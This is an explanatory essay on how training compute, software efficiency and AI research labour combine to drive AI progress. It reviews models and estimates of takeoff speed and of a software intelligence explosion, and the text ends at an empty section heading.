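# Training compute and research labour as drivers of AI progress, and whether training runs slow an AI takeoff

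## How compute and research labour combine to produce AI progress

Developers make AI systems more capable in two broad ways. They train them with more computation, and they find better algorithms and data, which produce more capability from each unit of computation. Human researchers used to do all of this research, but AI systems now do part of it. If AI systems came to do most of it, research labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips. This would begin a period known as an *AI takeoff*, and people who study it disagree about its speed largely because they disagree about the role of computation. Some expect large numbers of AI researchers to make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. Others argue that better software has depended on ever larger training runs and would stall without them. In more cautious economic studies, AI labour already speeds up research, but not by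 enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

### The inputs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that needs 10,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia chip, to train a model in 2022. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, about 1,000 chips will be enough two years later. Most of the terms used in the debate can be explained with this example.

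A model's *training compute*, T, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Software efficiency*, A, is the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. In the example, the requirement has fallen about ninefold, so A has risen about ninefold. Growth in A is called *software progress*, whether it comes from algorithms or from data. Suppose the developer trains on all 10,000 chips again in 2024, for as long as before. T is the same as in 2022, but the new model should be as good as one that would have taken 90,000 chips with the old methods. *Effective compute*, defined as A × T, has therefore risen about ninefold.

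OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Between then and 2026, the time needed to train a model that predicts text equally well fell by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

Anson Ho, of the research institute Epoch AI, explains effective compute using a graph that plots capability against training compute on a logarithmic axis. A better method shifts the curve to the left by some factor, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that factor. Ho notes that a single factor describes the shift only if the old and new curves are parallel.

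Training runs use only part of a developer's compute. *Experiment compute*, E, is used for trial runs that test research ideas and never become a product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. *Inference compute*, K, is used to run models after they are trained, including models that write code or propose experiments for the next round of research. *Cognitive labour* is the thinking part of research, whether humans (L) or AI systems do it, and is measured by its effect on research output rather than by the hours it takes.

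### The research law

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form human labour is the only input. With total research effort, R, in its place, the law is

Ȧ = R^λ A^(1−β)

where Ȧ is the amount by which software efficiency rises per unit of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when a developer adds research effort at a given moment. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ. The rate doubles if λ is 1, but rises by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

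The exponent β (beta) describes how past success affects the next discovery. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, R^λ A^(−β), so when β is above zero, the same effort yields slower percentage growth as software improves. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, constant research effort would give constant percentage growth, and if it were below zero, progress would speed up with no extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that weigh against this acceleration. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research, and studies of software and AI algorithms likewise find no acceleration without some further source of feedback.

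An example shows how much β matters. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and software efficiency, A, is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. If research effort then stays constant, A grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year instead of 3, and by only about 1.5 in the second. To keep A tripling every year, the developer also has to triple research effort every year.

When research effort grows at a steady rate, the ratio λ/β equals the *returns to software research*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems did all of the research and their effective number rose in proportion to A, software progress would accelerate with r above 1 and slow down with r below 1. Economists try to estimate r to find out whether it is above or below 1 for AI research.

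R is an artificial quantity that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one number, using chosen weights. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, reasoning that a developer who spends money well will buy each input until an extra dollar adds as much to research as it would if spent on any other input. If experiments take half the budget, 10% more experiment compute then raises R by about 5%. The *elasticity* of research effort with respect to experiment compute, meaning the percentage change in research effort caused by a 1% change in experiment compute, is therefore 0.5. This method works for small changes, but may not work when AI labour grows a thousandfold and experiment compute barely changes.

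### Why the inputs are not independent

Once AI systems do research, training compute and research labour are hard to separate, because developers use training compute to create the systems that do the research. This makes it hard to say which input matters more.

Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as K·C^γ. K is inference compute, which sets how many AI researchers can run at once. C is *capabilities*, or how well a model performs, which sets how much each of them contributes. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Since C depends on effective compute (A × T), a larger training run gives the developer both a better product and better AI researchers on the same inference chips. Software progress does the same because it also raises effective compute.

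The available figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this link is. One common measure of C is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship from Epoch's work, in which doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per point, from older work on the trade-off between training and inference. Together, these figures imply that doubling a training run's effective compute makes the same inference compute worth two to four times as many AI researchers. This range is weakly supported because, as Cunningham and colleagues warn, the estimate of γ combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models. But even the lower end implies that a developer with frozen training compute loses both a direct gain in its models and an improvement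 in the workforce that would have made the next discoveries.

The number of AI researchers can grow without more chips. Better software can reduce the compute needed to run a model, as well as the compute needed to train it, so the same chips can run more copies. Ho treats this inference efficiency as a separate kind of progress from the training efficiency that A measures.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

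*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) did much to shape how this question is now framed. Tom Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He set out to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. In his usage, automating tasks requires enough compute to run the AI in place of the workers, as well as an AI capable of the tasks. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he gives the example of an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough compute to run one copy of it. That AI could not automate half of all cognitive tasks, because one copy could not replace all the workers who do them.

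Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform a fifth of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he found anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. He acknowledged that the evidence was thin. One argument was that GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap. Another argument, which extrapolated from the relation between brain size and IQ in humans, gave a much smaller gap.

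For the speed, he broke the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. He estimated that with human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average and would take about eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. A more careful treatment of human investment, which included bottlenecks that the simple version ignored, raised the estimate to about twelve years.

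The full model then adds automation. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and uses this to estimate how many tasks AI can do. AI does those tasks in software research, chip research and the wider economy, which makes the next training run larger and its software better. This loop shortened the best-guess takeoff from about twelve years to about five. Epoch AI coded the model and ran 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, while one in ten took less than ten months and one in ten took more than twelve years.

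Some of Davidson's inputs look dated. He deliberately assumed slow software progress, with efficiency doubling only every two and a half years, whereas a threefold gain each year means a doubling in under eight months. He also estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency, but this relied on what he called a shaky estimate of how fast spending had grown. The model's structure has lasted better, as *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation and the economy, also takes effective compute as its core input.

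Davidson accounted for the possibility that compute would hold research back. In his model of software research, experiment compute does a fixed fraction of the tasks, as machines and equipment do in the rest of the economy, and no amount of human or AI labour can replace it. He thought experiments that need a lot of compute, and the need to rerun training runs of several months, could slow the step from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence, AI far beyond them at nearly every cognitive task. He still expected that step to probably take less than a year.

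Davidson also thought inference compute could replace some training compute. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved performance as much as using a model 30 times larger. If this works for other tasks, a developer can train a somewhat weaker model and run it for longer on each problem. Davidson guessed that this could shrink the training run required for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more.

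In the 2023 model, every input grows, including chips, and AI labour speeds up the growth of all of them. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), leave out the 2023 model's hardware research and rising compute budgets and ask how far better software alone could take AI progress. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period of accelerating software progress, driven by AI doing AI research, without growth in the stock of chips. Whether one can happen depends on how much a fixed stock of chips limits software progress.

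### Four ways compute could slow a takeoff

"Compute is the bottleneck" can mean at least four things, and a person can believe one of them and reject the rest.

Faster AI research does not by itself make training compute grow faster. A team of researchers can have a new idea in an afternoon, but building a chip factory or power station takes much longer. Better AI does feed back into compute to some extent, since it earns revenue that buys chips and can help to design them, and Davidson's model includes both effects. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop through revenue and investment in their theory, but leave it out of their main calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. If hardware progress continues at its old pace while software progress accelerates, only the software part of effective compute grows faster.

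Training runs also take time. A new way of training a model from scratch does little for a model that already exists, so the developer has to *retrain*, or train a new model from the beginning, to benefit from it. If a run lasts three months, discoveries that researchers make in its first week may have to wait for the next run, even if the developer has plenty of chips. This delay between knowing a better method and having a better model matters most when AI researchers need the better model to make their next discoveries.

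Software gains may also depend on larger training runs. Some improvements are *scale-dependent innovations*, changes in method whose efficiency gain grows with the training compute of the model that uses them. To the extent that software progress has come from these, A has risen partly because T has grown. A developer whose training compute was frozen would then gain less from each new idea, however many AI researchers it had.

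Research also needs experiments, because few people can tell by thought alone whether a change to an algorithm will help. Experiments use chips, so a shortage of chips affects R. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and experiment compute stays the same, each has a thousandth as much of it. Whether they can choose and design experiments so well that this hardly matters depends on how easily labour substitutes for experiment compute, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits the output.

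### What slow chip growth alone would cost

Historical rates are enough to work out the plainest of these effects. Cunningham and colleagues quote growth of 4 to 5 times a year in training compute since 2010, and an often-cited estimate of 3 times a year for software efficiency, though newer estimates of software progress run higher. With 4.5 for training compute, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

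ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60 a year

The logarithm is also the natural measure of pace, because scores such as the ECI have risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On these figures, training compute has accounted for 58% of the growth and software for 42%.

If AI researchers make software progress ten times faster, its growth rate rises from 1.10 to 10.99. The total growth rate is then 12.49 if training compute keeps growing as before (4.8 times the historical pace) and 10.99 if training compute stops growing (4.2 times). The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table, in which 1.0 is the historical pace.

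| Speed-up of software progress | Pace with training compute growing as before | Pace with training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 times | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Freezing compute growth slows progress by the same amount in every row, a little under 0.6 of the historical pace. This is a severe loss for a developer with modest help from AI, whose software progress would have to speed up 2.4 times just to keep the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, the freeze hardly matters. A year of progress at the historical pace would take 76 days with growing compute and 87 days without.

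The arithmetic assumes the tenfold speed-up. Under the research law, achieving it initially would take ten times the research effort if λ is 1, and a hundred times if λ is 0.5. Sustaining it is far harder. If r is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as software efficiency, which improves about 59,000-fold a year at ten times its historical growth rate. No developer could hire enough researchers to sustain that growth. Only AI labour that grows along with the software could supply the effort, and only if experiments keep pace.

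The table also assumes that the two inputs multiply, so a software improvement gives the same factor at every scale and would have happened even if training compute had not grown. If part of the historical threefold gain came from using the same methods in larger runs, a freeze would also reduce software progress, and the figures in the right-hand column are too high.

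## The view that AI research labour can outrun fixed compute

Several researchers argue that AI labour could supply the research effort that developers cannot hire, even with a fixed stock of chips. They observe that AI research effort is growing far faster than human research effort, so research should speed up sharply once AI systems do a large share of it. Software improvements might then enlarge the AI workforce enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

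### How fast AI research effort is growing

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. They estimate that this effort grows at least 25-fold a year, while the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4%.

If AI systems now contributed 1% as much to research as humans do, and their contribution grew 25-fold a year, they would match humans in about 17 months. Over the following year, the combined research effort of humans and AI would rise about thirteenfold.

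The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two annual rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Inference compute also grows roughly 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Better fine-tuning, prompting and tools might add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic, but this is not included in the 25.

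Much of this growth is growth in compute. To support the tenfold figure, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to effective training compute, which also grows more than tenfold a year, and argue that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. The underlying yearly growth rates are 4.5-fold for training compute, threefold for algorithmic efficiency and 2.5-fold for inference compute. Only the efficiency gain comes from software, so compute accounts for 69% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

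If both kinds of compute stopped growing, the threefold gain would remain, or a ninefold gain with Anthropic's extra factor. Even that may be too high. One of the arguments that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for the link between training and running costs implies that effective training compute must rise fourfold, not twofold, to halve the cost of running a model. A threefold gain in training efficiency would then allow only 1.7 times as many AI researchers. This is still far more than 4% a year, so the comparison still holds if compute is frozen, though less strongly.

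The paper's claim that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort depends on how one compares growth rates. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. But the research law is stated in terms of doublings, and AI research effort doubles about 80 times as fast as human effort. With compute frozen and a threefold software gain, it doubles about 28 times as fast.

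MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect current rates to last. They forecast the following average annual growth factors for the next decade.

| Input | Current rate | Forecast without a software feedback loop | Forecast with a software feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Inference compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI research effort | at least 25 | at least 12 | at least 50 |
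| Human researchers | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

They also give a more conservative scenario for the decade after AI research effort matches human effort. In this scenario, training compute has stopped growing because developers have run out of power, and there is no feedback loop. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over ten years. They estimate that a 600-fold increase would be enough to fit a century of ordinary technological progress into the decade.

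Algorithmic progress alone would supply a factor of about 10,000 in that scenario, well above 600. But the scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving at close to their old pace after training compute has stopped growing. This assumption is disputed, and comparing growth rates cannot settle it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse turn to estimates of the returns to software research, which they read as giving a roughly even chance of an accelerating software loop.

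### When the feedback accelerates

The threshold of r = 1 follows from the research law, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to R^λ A^(−β). If AI systems do all the research and R rises in proportion to A, then

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

When r = λ/β is above one, the exponent is positive and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before.

The size of λ − β determines how quickly the growth rate changes. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r is 1.25 and λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Five doublings, which make software 32 times as efficient, multiply the growth rate by 2^(0.2 × 5), or 2.

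Even this small speed-up compounds quickly. If the first doubling takes a month, the first five take just under four months and the next five just under two. If the sequence continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite in less than eight months. No real technology can do this, so r must eventually fall below one, and the size of the explosion depends on how much software improves before then.

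Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. Research gets harder in both cases, but at different rates. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (two, six, then 18), the work grows faster than the workforce, which only doubles. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. This corresponds to an r of about 0.6. If each doubling needs only half as many papers again as the last, the second needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and later doublings are faster still. In this case r is about 1.7.

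Software can still improve quickly during a fizzle. Eth and Davidson expect that the compute used to train a leading model will soon be enough to run millions of copies of it, so full automation would begin with a jump in research labour. They guess that this could cut the time software takes to double from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

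### Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure research effort by the number of people working in the field. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
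| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson rely most on computer vision, where the data are best, but even there the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is the weakest, and they warn readers not to rely on it. It is a typical improvement rate of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

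Training efficiency leaves out some gains from software research, such as better prompting, faster inference and abilities that older models lacked. Allowing for these, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers' compute grew throughout the years the estimates cover but would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. They made this reduction by judgement rather than calculation, and it moves r from almost certainly above 1 to possibly below it.

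Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also find that r is often above one, including for language models. But they consider the data weak and the models behind the estimates misspecified, and argue that targeted experiments would be more informative than another analysis of the same historical data.

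### A simulation with constant compute

How much progress would follow if r is a little above one? In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate the period after AI takes over all AI research, holding compute constant and letting AI labour grow in proportion to software.

Research effort in their model combines labour and experiment compute:

R = labour^α × E^(1−α)

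They set α, the weight on labour, at 0.5, so doubling AI labour while E stays fixed raises research effort by only about 41%. The condition for acceleration becomes λα > β, and r becomes λα/β, so the model already includes a penalty for holding E fixed.

Davidson and Houlden also measure software differently from A. They say software has doubled when it has improved enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Since training efficiency affects both the quality and the number of AI researchers, they assume software in this sense has recently doubled every three months, about twice as fast as training efficiency.

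The simulation has three main inputs: the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. To estimate the initial speed-up, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but they assume software progress speeds up only eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32. They rely partly on surveys, including one in which five researchers gave answers equivalent to about a tenfold speed-up.

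For r, they start from the computer vision estimate and adjust it in steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at new hardware scales | 1.7 |
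| Easy gains run out before AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. In the simulation, r then falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

Davidson and Houlden place that limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can do all AI research. They assume that training this AI uses about 10^28 FLOP. A person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP while they grow up and learn a profession, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from optimal. People see little data relative to the size of their brains, spend much of their time on irrelevant material, and rely on whatever learning methods evolved. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these estimates involve a good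 deal of guesswork.

To compare the results with history, Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress and compute with the other half. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. After thousands of runs with inputs drawn from their ranges, they report these probabilities:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
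|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and this jump would begin with AI that already matches the average researcher at an AI company. The model gives nearly the same figures if developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

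Most of the speed in the model comes from the eightfold jump at the beginning, and the feedback mainly keeps it from fading. With every input at its median, the model's equations give about 26 software doublings in the first year, or 3.2 years of overall progress. But the pace never gets more than about 16% above its level right after the jump. It peaks after eight doublings, when r drops below one, and then slows. If AI labour stayed constant after the initial jump, the same equations would give only about 11 doublings, or 1.4 years of progress.

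The faster cases need a higher r. Davidson and Houlden take an r of 2.5 as typical for a run in which software progress accelerates. The exponent is then 0.18, close to the 0.2 in the earlier example, and they round the result to five software doublings for each doubling of pace.

### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Davidson and Houlden count every improvement as extra copies, which treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that if enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

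Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can already do. Raising it is like adding more AI researchers. *Capability*, in this paper, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, so an AI that gets better at a task it could already do becomes more efficient but not more capable.

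Neither automating more research tasks nor making AI cheaper to run can sustain an explosion alone. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and humans have to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold, because the human tasks would limit it. If AI can do nearly every task but never becomes cheaper to run, the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find, and progress slows. Software progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of returns are above one.

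Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to humans. His estimate of the returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

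The efficiency condition looks much less secure. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to perform a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors gives returns of 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the weaker condition in 80%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

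The result counts against the view that sheer numbers of AI researchers will be enough, because the growth in numbers is the part most likely to fall short. It also shows how much the simulation depends on its exchange rate between quality and quantity. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only the cost of running a model and put r at 1 to 2, but they do not reduce this range to account for fixed compute. Applying the two compute discounts from their main estimate would lower it to about 0.4 to 0.8.

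Tadepalli's model leaves out both training compute and experiment compute, so it provides little evidence about whether compute would block an explosion. A shortage of experiments could prevent one even in draws where both of his conditions hold.

### The effect of growing compute on the estimates

Every estimate of r so far comes from a period when researchers' compute grew each year. If some of the software progress came from the extra compute, dividing all of that progress by growth in the number of researchers makes labour look more productive than it was.

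The equations that Davidson and Houlden use for research can show how large the error might be. In a period of steady growth, they imply

measured r = true r × (1 + [(1−α)/α] × [growth rate of E / growth rate of labour])

where "true r" is the return to labour when experiment compute does not grow. At their α of 0.5, the first fraction equals one. If experiment compute grew exactly as fast as the number of researchers, the measured r is therefore twice the true one. If it grew faster, the gap is wider.

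Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter for this reason, from 4 to 3. If they had halved it and kept their other adjustments in proportion, they would have ended at about 0.8 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the experiments that matter most are close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of chips, so researchers could run no more of these experiments than before. They add that research on prompting and fine-tuning needs less compute. If they are right, the useful supply of experiments hardly grew and the historical estimates need little correction. If much of the progress came from small experiments, the correction should be large, and r is probably below one.

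The table shows the model's results for the first year after full automation, with the other inputs held at their medians.

| Initial speed-up | r at the start | Software doublings in the first year | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.2 | 26 | 3.2 |
| 8 times | 0.8 | 15 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 32 times | 1.2 | 34 | 4.2 |

Lowering r to 0.8 cuts the year's progress by more than a third, but that is still almost twice as much as in a normal year. A small initial speed-up reduces progress more. If 900 times as much labour only doubles the pace of software progress, the first year produces about as much progress as any recent year, even with r above one. The strongest version of this view therefore depends at least as much on the size of the initial speed-up as on r, and the evidence for that speed-up is largely the opinion of a few researchers about conditions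 none of them has experienced.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds compute constant, which is cautious in one respect because developers would probably keep adding chips and so make further progress. But a simulation in which compute never changes cannot be used to test whether progress would continue without more of it. Progress continues in this one partly because the formula for research effort has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which means that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If the elasticity were below one, r would fall towards zero as the AI workforce grew.

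## The view that software progress depends on ever larger training runs

Davidson and Houlden based their pace of software progress on years when training runs were growing rapidly. Other researchers argue that much of this progress was a by-product of that growth. If they are right, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would start at a slower pace than they do in the simulation.

### Estimating the rate of software progress

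Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they infer it from models' performance, training compute and release dates. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed the estimates in February 2026, describes two methods.

The simpler way to measure software progress is to choose a level of capability and track how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. Few developers publish their training compute, so each trend uses data from only a few models, and comparing a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year.

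The alternative is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and time to many models at once. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the equation chosen. Ho and colleagues used this method in 2024 to produce the threefold annual gain that many forecasts still rely on. They assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

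Ho also lists three studies from 2025: one of his own with colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Study | Software gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
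| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty, so their widths are not strictly comparable. All six estimates mainly cover *pre-training*, when a model learns to predict text. They largely miss gains from *post-training*, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Benchmarks may instead make the estimates too high, because developers can tune a model to the tests and raise its scores faster than its usefulness.

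Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a gain of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He says his number might change from day to day, but he is more confident that the gain is severalfold a year. One of his checks compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The difference implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

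At a rate of 10 times a year, software should have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. But the two models have much the same basic design, and Ho doubts that the algorithmic differences between them could account for so large a gain. He thinks most of it comes from far better training data and from methods that save more compute the larger the training run.

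### Testing old methods against new ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that Ho's 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran *ablation* experiments, training small models with and without a given improvement and comparing the compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

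Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold, because the improvements partly overlap. The team then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture of experts* (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), none of which they had tested. This brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

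Much of the missing gain appeared when the team compared designs at several scales. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, processes all the tokens in a passage together. The team trained both kinds of model at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, which is tiny by current standards. They measured each model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts text, and subtracted 1.9 for the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss followed a power law:

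excess loss = k × T^(−α)

Here k is a constant and α (alpha) measures how fast the loss falls as training compute, T, rises. The fitted α is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so tenfold more compute cuts the Transformer's excess loss by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. An LSTM therefore needs a growing multiple of a Transformer's compute to match it. The multiple was 7.9 for a Transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, 29 at roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The fitted exponents imply that it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

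The other improvements showed no such pattern. Removing the main changes researchers had made to the Transformer since 2017 lowered the exponent only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, also had little effect on it.

The team identified one more scale-dependent innovation, a change in how developers divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a recipe under which a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times as large on less than twice as much data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes perform almost equally well at 10^20 FLOP, but under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive,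 Chinchilla's advantage is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about sevenfold at 10^23. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed each recipe in turn.

The team takes 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the gains since 2012 break down as follows.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
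|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two innovations account for 88% of the gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 needed to reach 22,000 might come from data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

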